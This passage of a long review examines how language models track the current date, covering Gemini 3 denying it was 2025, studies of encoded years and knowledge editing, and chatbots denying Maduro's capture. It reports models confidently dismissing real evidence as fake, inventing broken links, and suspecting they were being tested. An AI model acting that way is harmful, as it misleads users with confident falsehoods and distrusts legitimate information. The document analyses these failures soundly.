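The two demands are compatible in principle. An audit allows runs to end differently, as long as the conclusion doesn't depend on choices that correspond to nothing in the real world. Ye and colleagues make this distinction in another of their simulations, where 100 agents with fixed opinions shared posts about AI regulation. Like-minded agents clustered more when the starting network already tended to connect them. Ye and colleagues treat the starting network as a condition on the result, because real networks differ in the same way.

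Open-ended simulations are much harder to audit. A different prompt format might cause one extra betrayal in round 1 and a different set of alliances by round 20, and the difference would look like chance. To separate the prompt's effect from chance, researchers would have to run each version many times and check whether the two versions differ by more than repeated runs of one version do. Letting the agents change freely also takes them further from any opinions that someone has measured. Researchers therefore need to do the audit first, because without it they can't tell whether a surprising outcome reflects society or the prompt.

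### Feeding a simulation real data

Another way to limit drift is to keep supplying a simulation with real information. *SOCIOVERSE2* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this with economic statistics, news and other sources. The agents can see only what was public on the simulated date. Researchers can also split a run into two branches with the same history, add an event to one and compare what follows.

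In one test, GPT-4o answered a monthly consumer confidence survey for 5,000 simulated US households. Over 75 months, from January 2020 to March 2026, the resulting index correlated at 0.96 with the official one and beat 12 statistical methods. However, the method blends each month's simulated result with the previous month's official figure, so the official index regularly corrects the simulation. In a separate test, the average error rose from 1.36 to 2.53 points without this correction, and to 3.35 without current news and economic data.

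A model may also remember how past months turned out. Zhang and colleagues count only April to June 2026 as later than the knowledge cutoff. The average error in those months was 2.74 points, compared with 3.53 for the best statistical method, but three months are too few to show much. They give the cutoff as March 2026, which is odd for GPT-4o, because OpenAI released it in 2024. If the true cutoff was earlier, more of the 75 months were new to the model, and the main test is better evidence than it seems.

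In a second economic test, covering 32 months after the cutoff, 300 simulated manufacturers answered the survey behind the purchasing managers' index, which shows whether US industry is growing. The average error was 0.892 points, compared with 0.894 for repeating the previous month's figure. The simulation predicted the direction of change correctly 58.6% of the time, compared with 51.7% for market forecasts. These percentages fit 17 and 15 correct calls out of 29. Zhang and colleagues credit the simulated survey for this margin, but a difference this small could easily be luck.

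Their social media test bears more directly on how beliefs spread. It simulated 1,000 Twitter users during each of three controversies: MeToo, the end of the constitutional right to abortion in the US, and Black Lives Matter. Language models played the 300 most influential users, and simple mathematical rules governed the rest. The researchers set the rules' parameters on one week of each controversy and tested the simulation on another.

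The researchers tried five sets of rules on each controversy, and adding language models improved the match with the real movement of opinion in all 15 cases. The best correlation rose from 0.48 to 0.72 for MeToo, but only from 0.73 to 0.76 for the abortion ruling. This is evidence that the models add something, but each test had only 14 half-day steps, the researchers fed in major news at set points, and the models may have been trained on accounts of these famous events.

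Supplying a simulation with real news doesn't by itself show that it is accurate. Reji (2026), in *LLM-Agent-based Social Simulation for Attitude Diffusion*, describes 100 agents that searched the web for news while simulating the 15 days from an anti-immigration march in Dublin in April 2025. A web search can return articles written after the simulated day, which SocioVerse2 prevents by using dated sources. Reji also doesn't compare the agents' attitudes with any measurement of Irish opinion over those days.

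### What would count as tracking a real society

A convincing test would follow the same few thousand people for a year and regularly survey what they believe and whose opinions they see. The simulation would start from their first answers, use a model whose knowledge cutoff came before the first survey, and receive dated news but none of the later answers. Researchers would record its predictions in advance, as in forecasting tournaments.

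The scoring should focus on change. Most people keep most of their opinions from month to month, so a simulation that predicts almost no change can look accurate. Last month's figure can also be a hard forecast to beat, as it is for the purchasing managers' index. A useful simulation would have to predict better than both the assumption that nobody changes and a DeGroot model fitted to the first few surveys. It should also identify which people change and whom they start or stop listening to. Running a version without contact between agents would show whether their discussions contributed anything, and repeating the test with other models and prompt formats would show whether the results depend on those choices.

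Predicting the effect of an intervention is harder. Zhang and colleagues call "what if" experiments the most valuable use of simulation but admit that they are difficult to check, because the alternative never happened. A randomised experiment can supply the alternative. If researchers changed the news feed of a random half of the participants, the simulation would have to predict how much the two halves came to differ. An agent that had learned only the general trend from the news would predict the same change for both.

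## Gemini 3 and the year 2025

Giving a simulation dated news works only if the model accepts the date and the news. In November 2025, a new Google model rejected both. *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* (Hassabis, Kavukcuoglu and Pichai, 2025) announced the Gemini 3 family on 18 November. Google's developer page *Gemini 3 Pro 预览版* gives Gemini 3 Pro's knowledge cutoff as January 2025, nearly ten months before the announcement. According to Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried the model a day before its release.

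The review *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine* quotes Karpathy's account of how the model "refused to believe me that it is 2025" and kept suggesting that he was tricking it. When Karpathy showed it articles and images from 2025, it answered that they were all fake. It claimed that real Wikipedia entries were AI-generated and listed the "dead giveaways". It also pointed to tiny details in the thumbnails of Google image search results as signs of forgery.

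Karpathy then noticed that he had left the search tool off. Once he turned it on, the model searched the web and accepted that he had been right. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* adds that the model apologised.

The model failed to revise its picture of the world even though Karpathy had put good evidence directly into its context. Digital Watch concludes that language models depend entirely on their training data and tools, but the model didn't need a tool to obtain this evidence.

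This is one person's account of one conversation. Karpathy suspected that he had received an earlier version of the model with an out-of-date system prompt. If that prompt contained an old date, the developer's instructions conflicted with the user's claims. Developers generally train models to give more weight to the developer's instructions, so the mistake would have been partly Google's.

### Why more evidence didn't help

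The model's suspicion had some logic to it. People do try to fool chatbots, and image generators can produce a convincing fake. Bayes' rule shows why a suspicious model can ignore any number of articles:

odds of 2025 after the evidence = odds before × (chance of seeing this evidence if it is 2025 / chance of seeing it if it is 2024)

Suppose the model starts with a 1% chance that the year is 2025, or odds of 1 to 99. If it assumes that a prankster could produce the same articles as easily as an honest user could find them, the ratio in brackets is 1 and the chance stays at 1%, no matter how many articles the user provides. A search tool is much harder for the user to tamper with. If its results are 1,000 times more likely in 2025 than in 2024, the odds become about 10 to 1, or 91%.

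These numbers are invented, but they show that most of the error came from the starting odds. A model whose training data runs to January 2025 can't be in use in 2024. According to Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide*, Google shut down the preview version of Gemini 3 Pro on 9 March 2026 and moved developers to Gemini 3.1 Pro. From its release until that date, the model was between nine and fourteen months past its cutoff, so a guess of "about a year after my training data ends" would have been close throughout.

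The same review also reports that when Gemini 3 Pro failed to give the correct answer on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, it gave a wrong one 88% of the time instead of declining to answer. The figure was 51% for GPT-5.1 and 26% for Claude 4.5 Haiku.

### Telling the model the date

Whether a Gemini model gives the correct date depends largely on which product a person uses. In *Importance of Time Information in Gemini and Current Time Handling*, tanaikech (2025) describes asking for the date in three ways in June 2025. The Gemini app answered correctly. According to its response, it received the date and time with each request. Google AI Studio, a website for developers, and a Python program using Google's programming interface gave wrong dates. A model's explanation of its own information sources isn't reliable by itself, but this one fits the difference between the products.

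Gemini 2.5 had earlier made the same mistake in AI Studio as the model Karpathy used. In *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a thread on Google's developer forum, one user describes sending it a security camera picture. The model replied that the year on the picture was wrong. The user played along, and instead of correcting its date, the model concluded that it was April 2024 and that the user was sending it information from 2025.

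A model's mistake about the date can cause errors in other tasks. In *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future*, a user reports that a coding agent offered to add references to a website about a war, then invented links that didn't work. Its explanation was that it had thought 2026 was in the future. The Gemini app gave the same user current, working links. The user suspected that Google had trained the coding model differently, but the app may have done better because it had the date and a search tool.

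The obvious remedy is to write the date into the prompt. According to a copy in Tabbit's *Google official structured prompting agent workflow*, Google's prompting guide for Gemini 3 Flash, a smaller model in the family, recommends instructions including "Remember it is 2026 this year" and "Your knowledge cutoff date is January 2025". Stating both dates is sensible, because the gap between them explains why recent news will look unfamiliar to the model. But a year typed into a fixed prompt also goes out of date. An earlier version of the same instruction gave the year as 2025, and Tabbit advises developers to have their software fill in the year each time it runs.

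Supplying the date doesn't always work. In another forum thread, *Does the Gemini API natively know the current date*, a developer reports that the model handled simple cases but made mistakes in a project full of words such as "yesterday" and "today", even with the date in its instructions. A model given the date can still make mistakes in working out which events happened before it.

### News treated as fiction

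Gemini 3 Pro also sometimes rejected the correct date when its prompt supplied it. *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine* quotes Alice Blair, who writes a newsletter about recent events in AI and used the model to edit it. The system prompt gave the date as 18 November 2025. The summary of the model's reasoning, which Google makes visible, treated that date as an imagined future and the newsletter as fiction. It placed the real world in 2023 or 2024 and expressed doubt that GPT-5 existed. The model then returned ordinary editing suggestions that showed no sign of this. Another user reported that the model often doubted the date during coding work and sometimes doubted its own web search results.

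The pattern was still there in February 2026. One user asked Gemini 3 Pro, with search on, who led the US Department of War. The model correctly named Pete Hegseth, but its reasoning described the search results as possible satire or an alternate reality because they came from 2026 and mentioned a second Trump term. Asked about the leading language models, it classed GPT-5.2 and Grok 4 as speculation about the future. On another question, it concluded that its search results were almost certainly simulated and that someone was testing it. It cited the date in its prompt, 12 February 2026, as evidence, although supplying the date was meant to prevent this confusion.

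Gemini 3's answers were still nearly always reasonable. It treated the news as the premise of a story and answered correctly within that story. For a factual question, this only takes extra time and computing, since the model has to build an elaborate hypothetical before it answers. The risk is greater for an agent whose actions have real effects, because it may be less careful if it thinks the world is imaginary.

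These reports come from a few users who noticed something odd, so they don't show how common the problem was. They do show that a model can answer correctly while misunderstanding the situation, which a test that graded only the answers would have missed.

### Two measures of a model's current year

*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) suggests how a model could use one date in its answers while something else in it still points to another. The study used two methods to measure the current year encoded in much smaller models.

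They took the first measure from grammar. They gave a model the start of a sentence, such as "In 1960 there", and recorded the probability of each possible next word. After 1960 a model should favour "was" or "were", and after a future year "will", "is" or "are". These five words took up more than 90% of the probability on average. The *associative year* is the point where the past tense stops winning:

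associative year = the first year *y* for which P(past tense | *y*) < P(present or future tense | *y*)

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 60% to the past tense and 35% to the other forms after "In 2022 there", but 45% and 50% after "In 2023 there". If the past tense is also more likely for every earlier year, the model's associative year is 2023. Because the prompt contains no question about the present, the measure reflects the model's implicit assumption about the current year.

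The second measure is the *declarative year*, the year the model gives when asked. The researchers used ten prompts, such as "As of today, what is the year?", and averaged the answers.

They first tested the associative year on 13 base models, which are trained to continue text but not yet to follow instructions. It differed from the cutoff year, when the training data ended, by 0.85 years on average. An older method, which looks for the dated version of a text that a model predicts best, missed by 2.71 years. Adding a month to the prompt ("In 2023 May there") cut the average error to 0.75 years, and one model that was off by five years accounted for more than half of the remaining error. The associative year fell before the cutoff year in eight of the 13 models and after it in only one. A model in use needs an estimate later than its cutoff, so most of these errors were in the wrong direction.

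Asking about recent events worked much worse. The researchers asked two sizes of OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, about the latest instance of 18 recurring things, such as which place hosted the most recent Winter Olympics. The base versions gave the answer that was correct at their training cutoff 4% of the time and an outdated answer 81% of the time. The versions trained to follow instructions refused to answer 54% of the questions and gave the up-to-date answer to 25%. Even when a model's training data covers the newest event, the model may name an earlier one, probably because the data contains far more about the earlier one.

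### When each year appears in training

The developers of OLMo 2 have published its training data and intermediate versions, so the researchers could follow both years through training. The model first learns from a large collection of web text and then from a smaller, better-quality one. Between the end of the first stage and the end of the second, the associative year rose from 2021 to 2023 in the version with 1 billion weights and from 2022 to 2024 in the version with 7 billion. It then stayed about the same through the rest of training. Counts of how often each tense followed phrases like "In 2022 there" shifted in the same direction between the two collections.

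The declarative year was inconsistent in these early stages. After the second stage, the smaller model's answers averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years across wordings. Its most likely year had a probability of only about 6%. After fine-tuning on example conversations, which teaches a model to follow instructions, all ten prompts produced 2023, with an average probability of 60%.

The improvement might have come from learning to follow instructions or from the years mentioned in the conversations. To separate the two, the researchers removed every example with a number of 1000 or more, about a quarter of the data, and repeated the fine-tuning. The model then answered 2021 whenever it gave a year. Learning to follow instructions had made the answers consistent, but the model needed the years in the data to answer 2023.

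After normal training, both measures give about the same year, so a developer would have no reason to suspect that there are two measures.

### Evidence for separate mechanisms

The researchers studied how the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 chose a tense. As a model reads a word, each of its layers turns the word into a long list of numbers. They searched these lists for a single direction that carried the year's effect on tense. When they ran the model on one year and copied in the value along that direction from a run on another year, the verb changed as it would for the second year. This worked from layer 4 to layer 22, at the last token of the year.

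Copying along a random direction matched the expected tense in only 14% of cases, which is the share of cases where the tense should have stayed the same anyway. In early layers, the swap also worked with numbers from sums, such as the 1789 in "999 - 1 + 1789 is", so the model seems to detect anything that looks like a year first and process its meaning later. Van Adrichem and colleagues compare this to recalling a fact about an entity, where the year is the entity and the tense is the fact.

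A question about today's date contains no year to swap, so the researchers instead switched off parts of the model, five layers at a time, and measured how much the answer changed. For the tense task, this confirmed that the year itself mattered. For the direct question, different parts mattered for different wordings, such as "What is the current year?" and "Date today:". The most influential word was often the first one, even when it had nothing to do with time.

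The paper concludes that the two years depend on different mechanisms. The part about tense is well supported. The other part is based on a failure to find a common pathway in one model. The method was fairly blunt, and switching off the processing of the first word tends to disrupt a model in general. A more direct test would be to change one year and see whether the other changes too.

### Three attempted repairs

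The simplest fix was to add the sentence "The current year is" and a target year to the system prompt. The researchers tried every year from 1900 to 2250 on two versions of the 1-billion model. The ordinary version gave the target year as its declarative year in 50.7% of cases. The other version, fine-tuned with the sentence "The current year is 2023" throughout, did so in 94.6%. It had evidently learned to use the year in the prompt, even though that year never changed during training. But its associative year matched the target in only 1.7% of cases.

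The 1.7% success rate understates the prompt's effect. The associative year always stayed between 2019 and 2030, so only 12 of the 351 targets could have been matched. The model matched six of them, while a model stuck on one year would have matched one. The prompt could therefore move the associative year within a few years of the cutoff, which is where most deployed agents need it, but it couldn't make the model use grammar that fit 1950 or 2200 as the current year.

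Larger models did better, though not consistently. With Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, the prompt set the declarative year in 100% of cases and the associative year in 53.3%. With the 9-billion-parameter version, the figures were 100% and 1.1%. Google's open Gemma 3 showed the reverse, with 98.6% and 31.1% for the 12-billion-parameter version and 29.6% and 25.6% for the 27-billion-parameter version.

The second repair changed the fine-tuning data. The researchers added a constant to every four-digit number in the conversations, from −35 to +200, and trained eight models this way. The third was weight editing, which alters a few of a model's weights directly to change a particular association. One method edited the declarative year and another edited the link between years and tenses. Each cell gives the declarative year first and the associative year second:

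| Target | Shifted fine-tuning | Edit of declarative year | Edit of year and tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 1988 / 2020 | 1988 / 2023 | 2023 / 1988 |
| 2005 | 2005 / 2020 | 2005 / 2023 | 2023 / 1999 |
| 2008 | 2008 / 2020 | 2008 / 2022 | 2023 / 2005 |
| 2017 | 2017 / 2020 | 2017 / 2022 | 2022 / 2017 |
| 2029 | 2030 / 2029 | 2029 / 2022 | 2023 / 2029 |
| 2041 | 2041 / 2040 | 2041 / 2020 | 2023 / 2041 |
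| 2058 | 2058 / 2050 | 2058 / 2022 | 2023 / 2060 |
| 2223 | 2223 / 2022 | 2223 / 2020 | 2022 / 2223 |

The two editing columns are the best evidence that the years are separate, because each edit changed the year it targeted and left the other roughly the same.

Fine-tuning matched the target associative year in one of eight cases, 2029. It came within a year of the 2041 target and reached 2050 when the target was 2058. It failed completely to move the year backward, but updating a model doesn't require that. Judged by the crossover year alone, fine-tuning looks like a reasonable way to move a model forward by a decade or two.

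The fine-tuned models did less well on a second score, which compares a model's choice of tense for every year from 1900 to 2250 with the ideal pattern of always using the past tense before the target year and never after it. Lower scores are better. A model that always gave the two tenses equal odds would score 0.69 with natural logarithms. The fine-tuned models for 2029, 2041 and 2058 scored 0.81, 1.24 and 1.52, so although they switched tense in about the right place, they were often wrong elsewhere. The tense edits scored 0.10 or less.

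The researchers didn't combine the two fixes. Changing the tense and also putting a date in the system prompt might shift both years, since each fix worked alone, and the experiment would be easy to run.

### How far this explains Gemini

van Adrichem and colleagues mention Karpathy's exchange as an example of the trouble that a wrong sense of time can cause, but they tested only open models with at most 27 billion weights. They didn't test Gemini 3. Any link between the two is an inference.

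In the newsletter case, the prompt told Gemini 3 Pro that the date was 18 November 2025. The model wrote as if it were, but in its reasoning it still placed the real world in 2023 or 2024. The study also cites a post by Willison about Nano Banana, a Google image model. That model has a documented cutoff of June 2025 but described December 2024 as being in the future. So a model can have data from after a date and still place itself before it, as most of the 13 base models did when choosing a tense.

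But nobody has shown that a lagging associative year produces explicit, lengthy arguments like Gemini's. Preferring "was" to "will" is much milder than accusing someone of forging Wikipedia. Blair suspects that Google trained the model so heavily on tests that it treats ordinary situations as tests too. She reports that even during a casual coding task, it estimated a 10% to 65% chance that it was being evaluated. Training a model to resist malicious instructions hidden in web pages could also make it suspicious of anything unexpected.

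These explanations could all be partly true. Researchers could compare them by showing the model equally surprising news from before and after its training cutoff, without dates. A model that is generally suspicious of tests should doubt both, while a model that is wrong about the current date should mainly doubt the later news. The researchers would have to choose obscure events, because the model would recognise some of the earlier news.

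### Updating the weights

If a date in the prompt doesn't affect everything a model has learned, the more thorough remedy is to change the model's weights. A developer can train the model further on newer text (continued training) or change selected facts while trying to leave everything else alone (knowledge editing).

OLMo 2's two-stage training hints at what continued training can do. Training on a second, smaller collection of text moved the associative year forward by two years in both model sizes, which the system prompt rarely did. It didn't improve the declarative year, which became accurate only after fine-tuning on conversations. A developer who wants to update both would probably need to train on new text first and new example conversations afterward. This evidence is indirect, because the second stage came before the model was finished and its text also differed in quality from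 the first stage's.

Old text in the training data may also outweigh new text, judging by OLMo 2's outdated answers about recent events. Rewording the new facts in many ways can help, as it did in the GPT-3 experiment with invented chatbots.

Continued training can also damage a model's existing knowledge, because new and old knowledge share the same weights. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and developers usually limit it by mixing older material into the new training data. Some older facts also need to be kept as facts about the past. After training on the news that Friedrich Merz became German chancellor in May 2025, a model should still be able to answer that Olaf Scholz was chancellor in 2023.

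Knowledge editing looks more precise, and a little algebra shows where the precision ends. van Adrichem and colleagues edited the declarative year with ROME, a method that changes one weight matrix inside the model. Call the matrix *W*. It receives a list of numbers *k* that represents the subject, and its output *Wk* helps determine what the model says about that subject. To make the output *v* instead, a simplified version of the method replaces *W* with

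*W*′ = *W* + (*v* − *Wk*)*k*ᵀ / (*k*ᵀ*k*)

Multiplying by *k* gives *W*′*k* = *Wk* + (*v* − *Wk*) = *v*, as intended. For any other subject, represented by *m*, the output changes by

(*v* − *Wk*) × (*k*ᵀ*m*) / (*k*ᵀ*k*)

The last fraction measures how much *m* overlaps with *k*. If it is 0, the output for *m* doesn't change, and if it is 0.1, the output shifts by a tenth of the full edit. The real method also accounts for which inputs are common, to keep these shifts small.

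Both weaknesses of editing follow from this formula. A consequence of the new fact may belong to a subject that overlaps little with the edited one. If an edit attaches "Merz" to the German chancellorship, the output for "Olaf Scholz" may not change, and the model may still describe Scholz as the current chancellor. The edit also wrongly changes the output for unrelated subjects that have some overlap with the edited one. One such change is harmless, but many add up. If each edit shifts an unrelated output by 1% of a full edit in a random direction, 10,000 edits typically shift it by 0.01 × √10,000 = 1, as much as a deliberate edit would.

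The experiments on the year show the first weakness. If the current year is 2041, a sentence about 2035 should be in the past tense, yet the edit that made the model state 2041 left its associative year at 2020. The tense edit generalized somewhat better. The researchers trained it on sentence openings such as "In 2035 she", and it also worked on "In 2035 there", but it never changed the model's answer to the direct question about the current year.

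The results also hint at the second weakness. After fine-tuning, the unedited model answered all ten direct questions with a year, but seven of the eight models given the tense edit failed to do so on at least one question. The study doesn't report whether the edits damaged knowledge unrelated to dates, which a developer would need to know before using them in a real product.

Editing therefore suits a few isolated corrections better than a year's worth of news. Continued training can cover far more, but it takes time, and the updated model has a cutoff too. With either method, the model still needs to accept evidence about events it has never heard of. Developers could train for that directly, using examples set months after the cutoff, in which strange but well-sourced news turns out to be true. Unlike a particular date, that lesson would stay correct for as long as people used the model.

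## Chatbots and the capture of Nicolás Maduro

Gemini 3 rejected news that a user showed it, but a chatbot can also get the news wrong because it doesn't search for it. On Saturday 3 January 2026, US forces raided Caracas, captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and flew him out of the country. A little before 9 am Eastern time, hours after the raid, the magazine Wired asked four AI products why the United States had invaded Venezuela and captured its leader. According to the excerpts in Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*, Wired used the free, default versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini because most people use those. The fourth product was Perplexity, an AI search service that advertises real-time answers.

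Gemini answered correctly. Claude first replied that it had no information about the event, then searched the web and corrected itself. ChatGPT wrote "That didn't happen", added that Maduro was still in power, and blamed the user's confusion on sensational headlines and social media misinformation. Perplexity also denied the invasion and suggested that any reports of it came from misinformation or hypothetical scenarios.

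Claude's first reply, like ChatGPT's, was based on old information, but Claude then found evidence and revised its answer.

### Expected behaviour or product defect

Wired called the wrong answers "expected behavior", because a model's knowledge stops at its cutoff. The version of ChatGPT that Wired used had a cutoff of September 2024.

The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University disputed this in CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026). On 5 January, it asked ChatGPT the same question, and ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the Tow Center blamed inconsistent decisions about when to search. It noted that OpenAI advertises ChatGPT as choosing to search based on the question, and argued that if this feature fails on a plain question about current events, the failure is "a product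 defect".

The second test shows that the cutoff wasn't enough to cause the error, but it doesn't show why the decision to search changed. In *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus reported that ChatGPT was answering correctly a couple of hours after Wired's test. He assumed that OpenAI had patched the problem. ChatGPT might also have become more likely to search once the event was widely covered online, or its decision to search may vary from one attempt to the next. One question asked on one morning isn't enough evidence to tell which explanation is right.

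If OpenAI did patch the problem, the patch was narrow. Republic World's *How AI Has Skewed Narrative of Venezuelan President Nicolas Maduro’s Capture* (2026) describes another test on 5 January. When asked whether Trump had captured Maduro, ChatGPT drew on news articles but treated them as speculative. When asked whether the action was legal under international law, it said that Trump was not the sitting president and called the event fictitious. ChatGPT may not have treated the legal question as one that required the news. In That Howling Infinite's *Arguing with a gaslighting chatbot* (2026), a blog post published as late as April, describes ChatGPT denying the capture when the blogger mentioned it in passing.

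Perplexity's error also seems to have started before the model wrote anything. A spokesperson told Wired that the company's system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and so had given it fewer computing resources, which could have led to an answer from old data.

The Tow Center's account of the cause is more convincing than Wired's. But their disagreement is partly about words, since an error can be predictable from the way a product works and still be a defect. Neither account explains why the answers were confident. A model with old data and no search results could have replied that it had no information about events after September 2024.

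### When a search is worth its cost

Chatbots don't search for every question, because live search is expensive and slows the answer down. Automated routing decides which questions need it, and according to CJR, the companies don't disclose how. In principle, the decision is a comparison of costs. Let *p* be the chance that an answer from memory is out of date, *H* the harm that such an answer does, and *c* the cost of a search. If searching reliably fixes the answer, a chatbot should search when

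*p* × *H* > *c*, or equivalently *p* > *c* / *H*

If the harm is 100 and a search counts as a loss of 1, the chatbot should search whenever *p* is above 1%. Suppose a model estimates *p* at 0.5% when it is really 30%. It skips the search because the expected loss by its estimate is only 0.5, but the real expected loss is 30. If the model instead estimates *p* at 30% when it is really 0.5%, it searches, taking a loss of 1 to avoid an expected loss of 0.5. This second mistake does much less damage, so a chatbot that is unsure about *p* should lean towards searching.

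Even a crude estimate would have been enough in Maduro's case. Suppose that a president like him leaves office at some random time, on average once in eight years. About 1.25 years passed between ChatGPT's cutoff and the raid, so the chance that he had gone by then was

1 − e^(−1.25/8) ≈ 14%

That is far above the 1% threshold, even before counting the question itself as evidence. People rarely ask why an invasion happened if there hasn't been one. Some do, because they are mistaken or want to trick the chatbot, but a search would also show that no invasion had happened.

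The company pays for the search, while the user suffers most of the harm. If a company counted only a tenth of that harm, its threshold for searching would rise from 1% to 10%. This is an incentive rather than a documented policy, but it is one reason to want the routing rules to be public.

### What models know about their own knowledge

A model can estimate *p* better if it knows where its own knowledge ends. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models know this, using a benchmark called FinDendro. They were concerned with backtesting, in which researchers test a model by having it "predict" past markets, because the test is worthless if the model remembers what happened.

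FinDendro contains 2,226 dated facts about the US economy from 1999 to 2026. These are 1,353 monthly figures such as inflation and exchange rates, 540 share prices and 333 interest-rate outcomes. Each fact appears in several questions. One asks for the value, for example US inflation in June 2023, with the options 3.0%, 3.4%, 3.2% and 2.8%. Another offers each value twice, once with the statement "I know this value" and once as a guess. The researchers can then compare the facts a model gets right with those for which it selects "I know this value".

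For 47% of the numerical facts, last month's figure was still the closest option, so a model could answer correctly by repeating it. The researchers left those facts out when measuring knowledge, and weighted the interest-rate questions so that a model couldn't do well by always answering "unchanged". This left 1,340 controlled facts, on which guessing would score about 27%.

| Model | Correct on controlled facts | Claimed to know | Correct when it claimed to know | Correct when it didn't |
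|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 38% | 95% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 28% | 65% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 20% | 83% | 34% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 43% | 48% | 58% | 29% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36% | 71% | 38% | 31% |

GPT-5 evidently knows more than it claims, but the gap is smaller than the difference between 76% and 38%. The 38% covers all 2,226 facts. On the controlled facts alone, the published breakdown implies that GPT-5 claimed to know about 45%. Some of its correct answers must also have been lucky guesses. If it knew a share *k* of the answers and guessed the rest at chance, then *k* + 0.27(1 − *k*) = 0.76, which gives *k* ≈ 67%. A model that is fairly sure of a share price but not certain also has some reason to call its answer a guess.

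This mistake also does less harm to the decision to search, since a model that underrates its memory only runs some unnecessary searches. Llama-3.3-70B makes the more harmful mistake of overrating its memory. Its accuracy fell to chance after mid-2021, but it kept reporting that it could answer a substantial share of the questions until early 2023. If it searched only for the rest, many of its answers about that period would be little better than guesses. The gap of seven quarters hardly changed when the researchers moved the thresholds that defined its two endpoints. However, they measured precise financial figures, and Llama may well recall an election from 2022 better than an exchange rate.

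FinDendro doesn't fully explain ChatGPT's denial. GPT-5 has the same stated cutoff as the version that Wired used, and both its knowledge and its claims to knowledge ended in the quarter containing that cutoff. It disclaimed knowledge of all 231 controlled facts from later dates. But every FinDendro question includes a month, which a model can compare with its cutoff. Wired's question contained no date, so ChatGPT first had to recognise that the event might be recent.

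The prompt's wording also affects how often a model claims to know the outcome. When asked to predict a past value, GPT-5 claimed to know it 39% of the time. Adding an instruction to answer as if it were the month before reduced this to 1%, while accuracy only fell from 76% to 75%. A router that relied on such claims would be unreliable, because one sentence in the prompt can nearly eliminate them.

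*FinCutBench* (2026) found that the cutoff dates Anthropic and Google publish for Claude and Gemini closely match where the models' knowledge of financial facts ends. For Claude Haiku 4.5, both the published "reliable knowledge" date and the measured date were February 2025. But a model asked for its own cutoff can be far off. In *LLMLagBench* (2025), OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B gave its cutoff as September 2021, two years before the date the benchmark measured.

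A model can also be out of date about changes that its training data covers, as with OLMo 2's answers about recent events. *ViAdminShift* (2026) tested 16 models on Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform, which merged many local units. When questions about absorbed units gave no date, 12 of the models gave only the old arrangement in 89% to 100% of answers. Models that know about the reform often give the old arrangement unless the question mentions the reform. The other four, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, gave only the old arrangement in 6% to 70% of answers, and in 0% to 38% when the system prompt contained a date after the reform. So *p* isn't zero for changes before the cutoff either, and for the newest models, stating the date reduces it.

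### What prompts a chatbot to search

In *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026) wrote 200 questions about facts in news articles from 17 and 18 November 2025 and 200 about common knowledge, and let commercial models decide whether to search for the answers. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched for at least 90% of the news questions and only 1% of the others. This is good evidence that some chatbots can tell when they need to look something up.

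Part of this skill depended on hints in the wording, such as a year or the word "recent". These are the search rates on the news questions:

| Model | With a time hint | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 98% | 82% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 99% | 77% |
| Mistral Small | 34% | 2% |

Wired's question contained no such hint. If a product like GPT-5 mini skips the search for about one in five questions of this kind, a single failure by ChatGPT isn't very surprising.

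Mistral Small, from June 2025, searched for only 20% of the news questions, although it answered correctly in 38 of the 39 cases where it did. When it didn't search, it usually replied that it lacked the information to answer, so it seems to have detected that information was missing without trying to find it. The prompt may partly explain this, because it limited searches to current information or obscure facts. Due to an error in the researchers' code, GPT-5 mini never received that instruction, so the differences between models are less informative than the effect of time hints within each model.

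### Searching by default

The simplest remedy is to search for everything. For two weeks in February 2026, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues asked six chatbots multiple-choice questions about that day's BBC reports in six languages (*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, 2026). With search on, the two best, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4, answered at least 95% correctly. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored above 90%, and GPT-5 scored 85%. On the US and Canadian questions, turning search off lowered accuracy by 31 to 46 percentage points.

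These conditions favoured the chatbots because the questions stated the date, unlike Wired's, and came with answer options. In a one-day trial without the options, accuracy was 16 to 17 points lower. Over 70% of the errors came from failing to find a suitable source. All six chatbots did worst in Hindi, where they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet.

Searching can also introduce errors of its own. If an answer is still wrong with probability *q* after a search, the rule becomes

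*p* > *q* + *c* / *H*

With *q* at 5%, about the error rate of the best chatbots on the BBC questions, the threshold rises from 1% to 6%. The 14% estimate for Maduro would still justify a search. A question about a settled fact might not justify one, since the five models in Pathirage and Srijomkwan's study answered at least 98.5% of the common-knowledge questions correctly from memory. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) found that search also makes models worse at declining to answer questions that have no answer. Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) report in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* that search raised GPT-5.4's accuracy on fast-changing facts only from 48.6% to 70.1%, partly because conflicting pages misled it.

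### Better routing and dated answers

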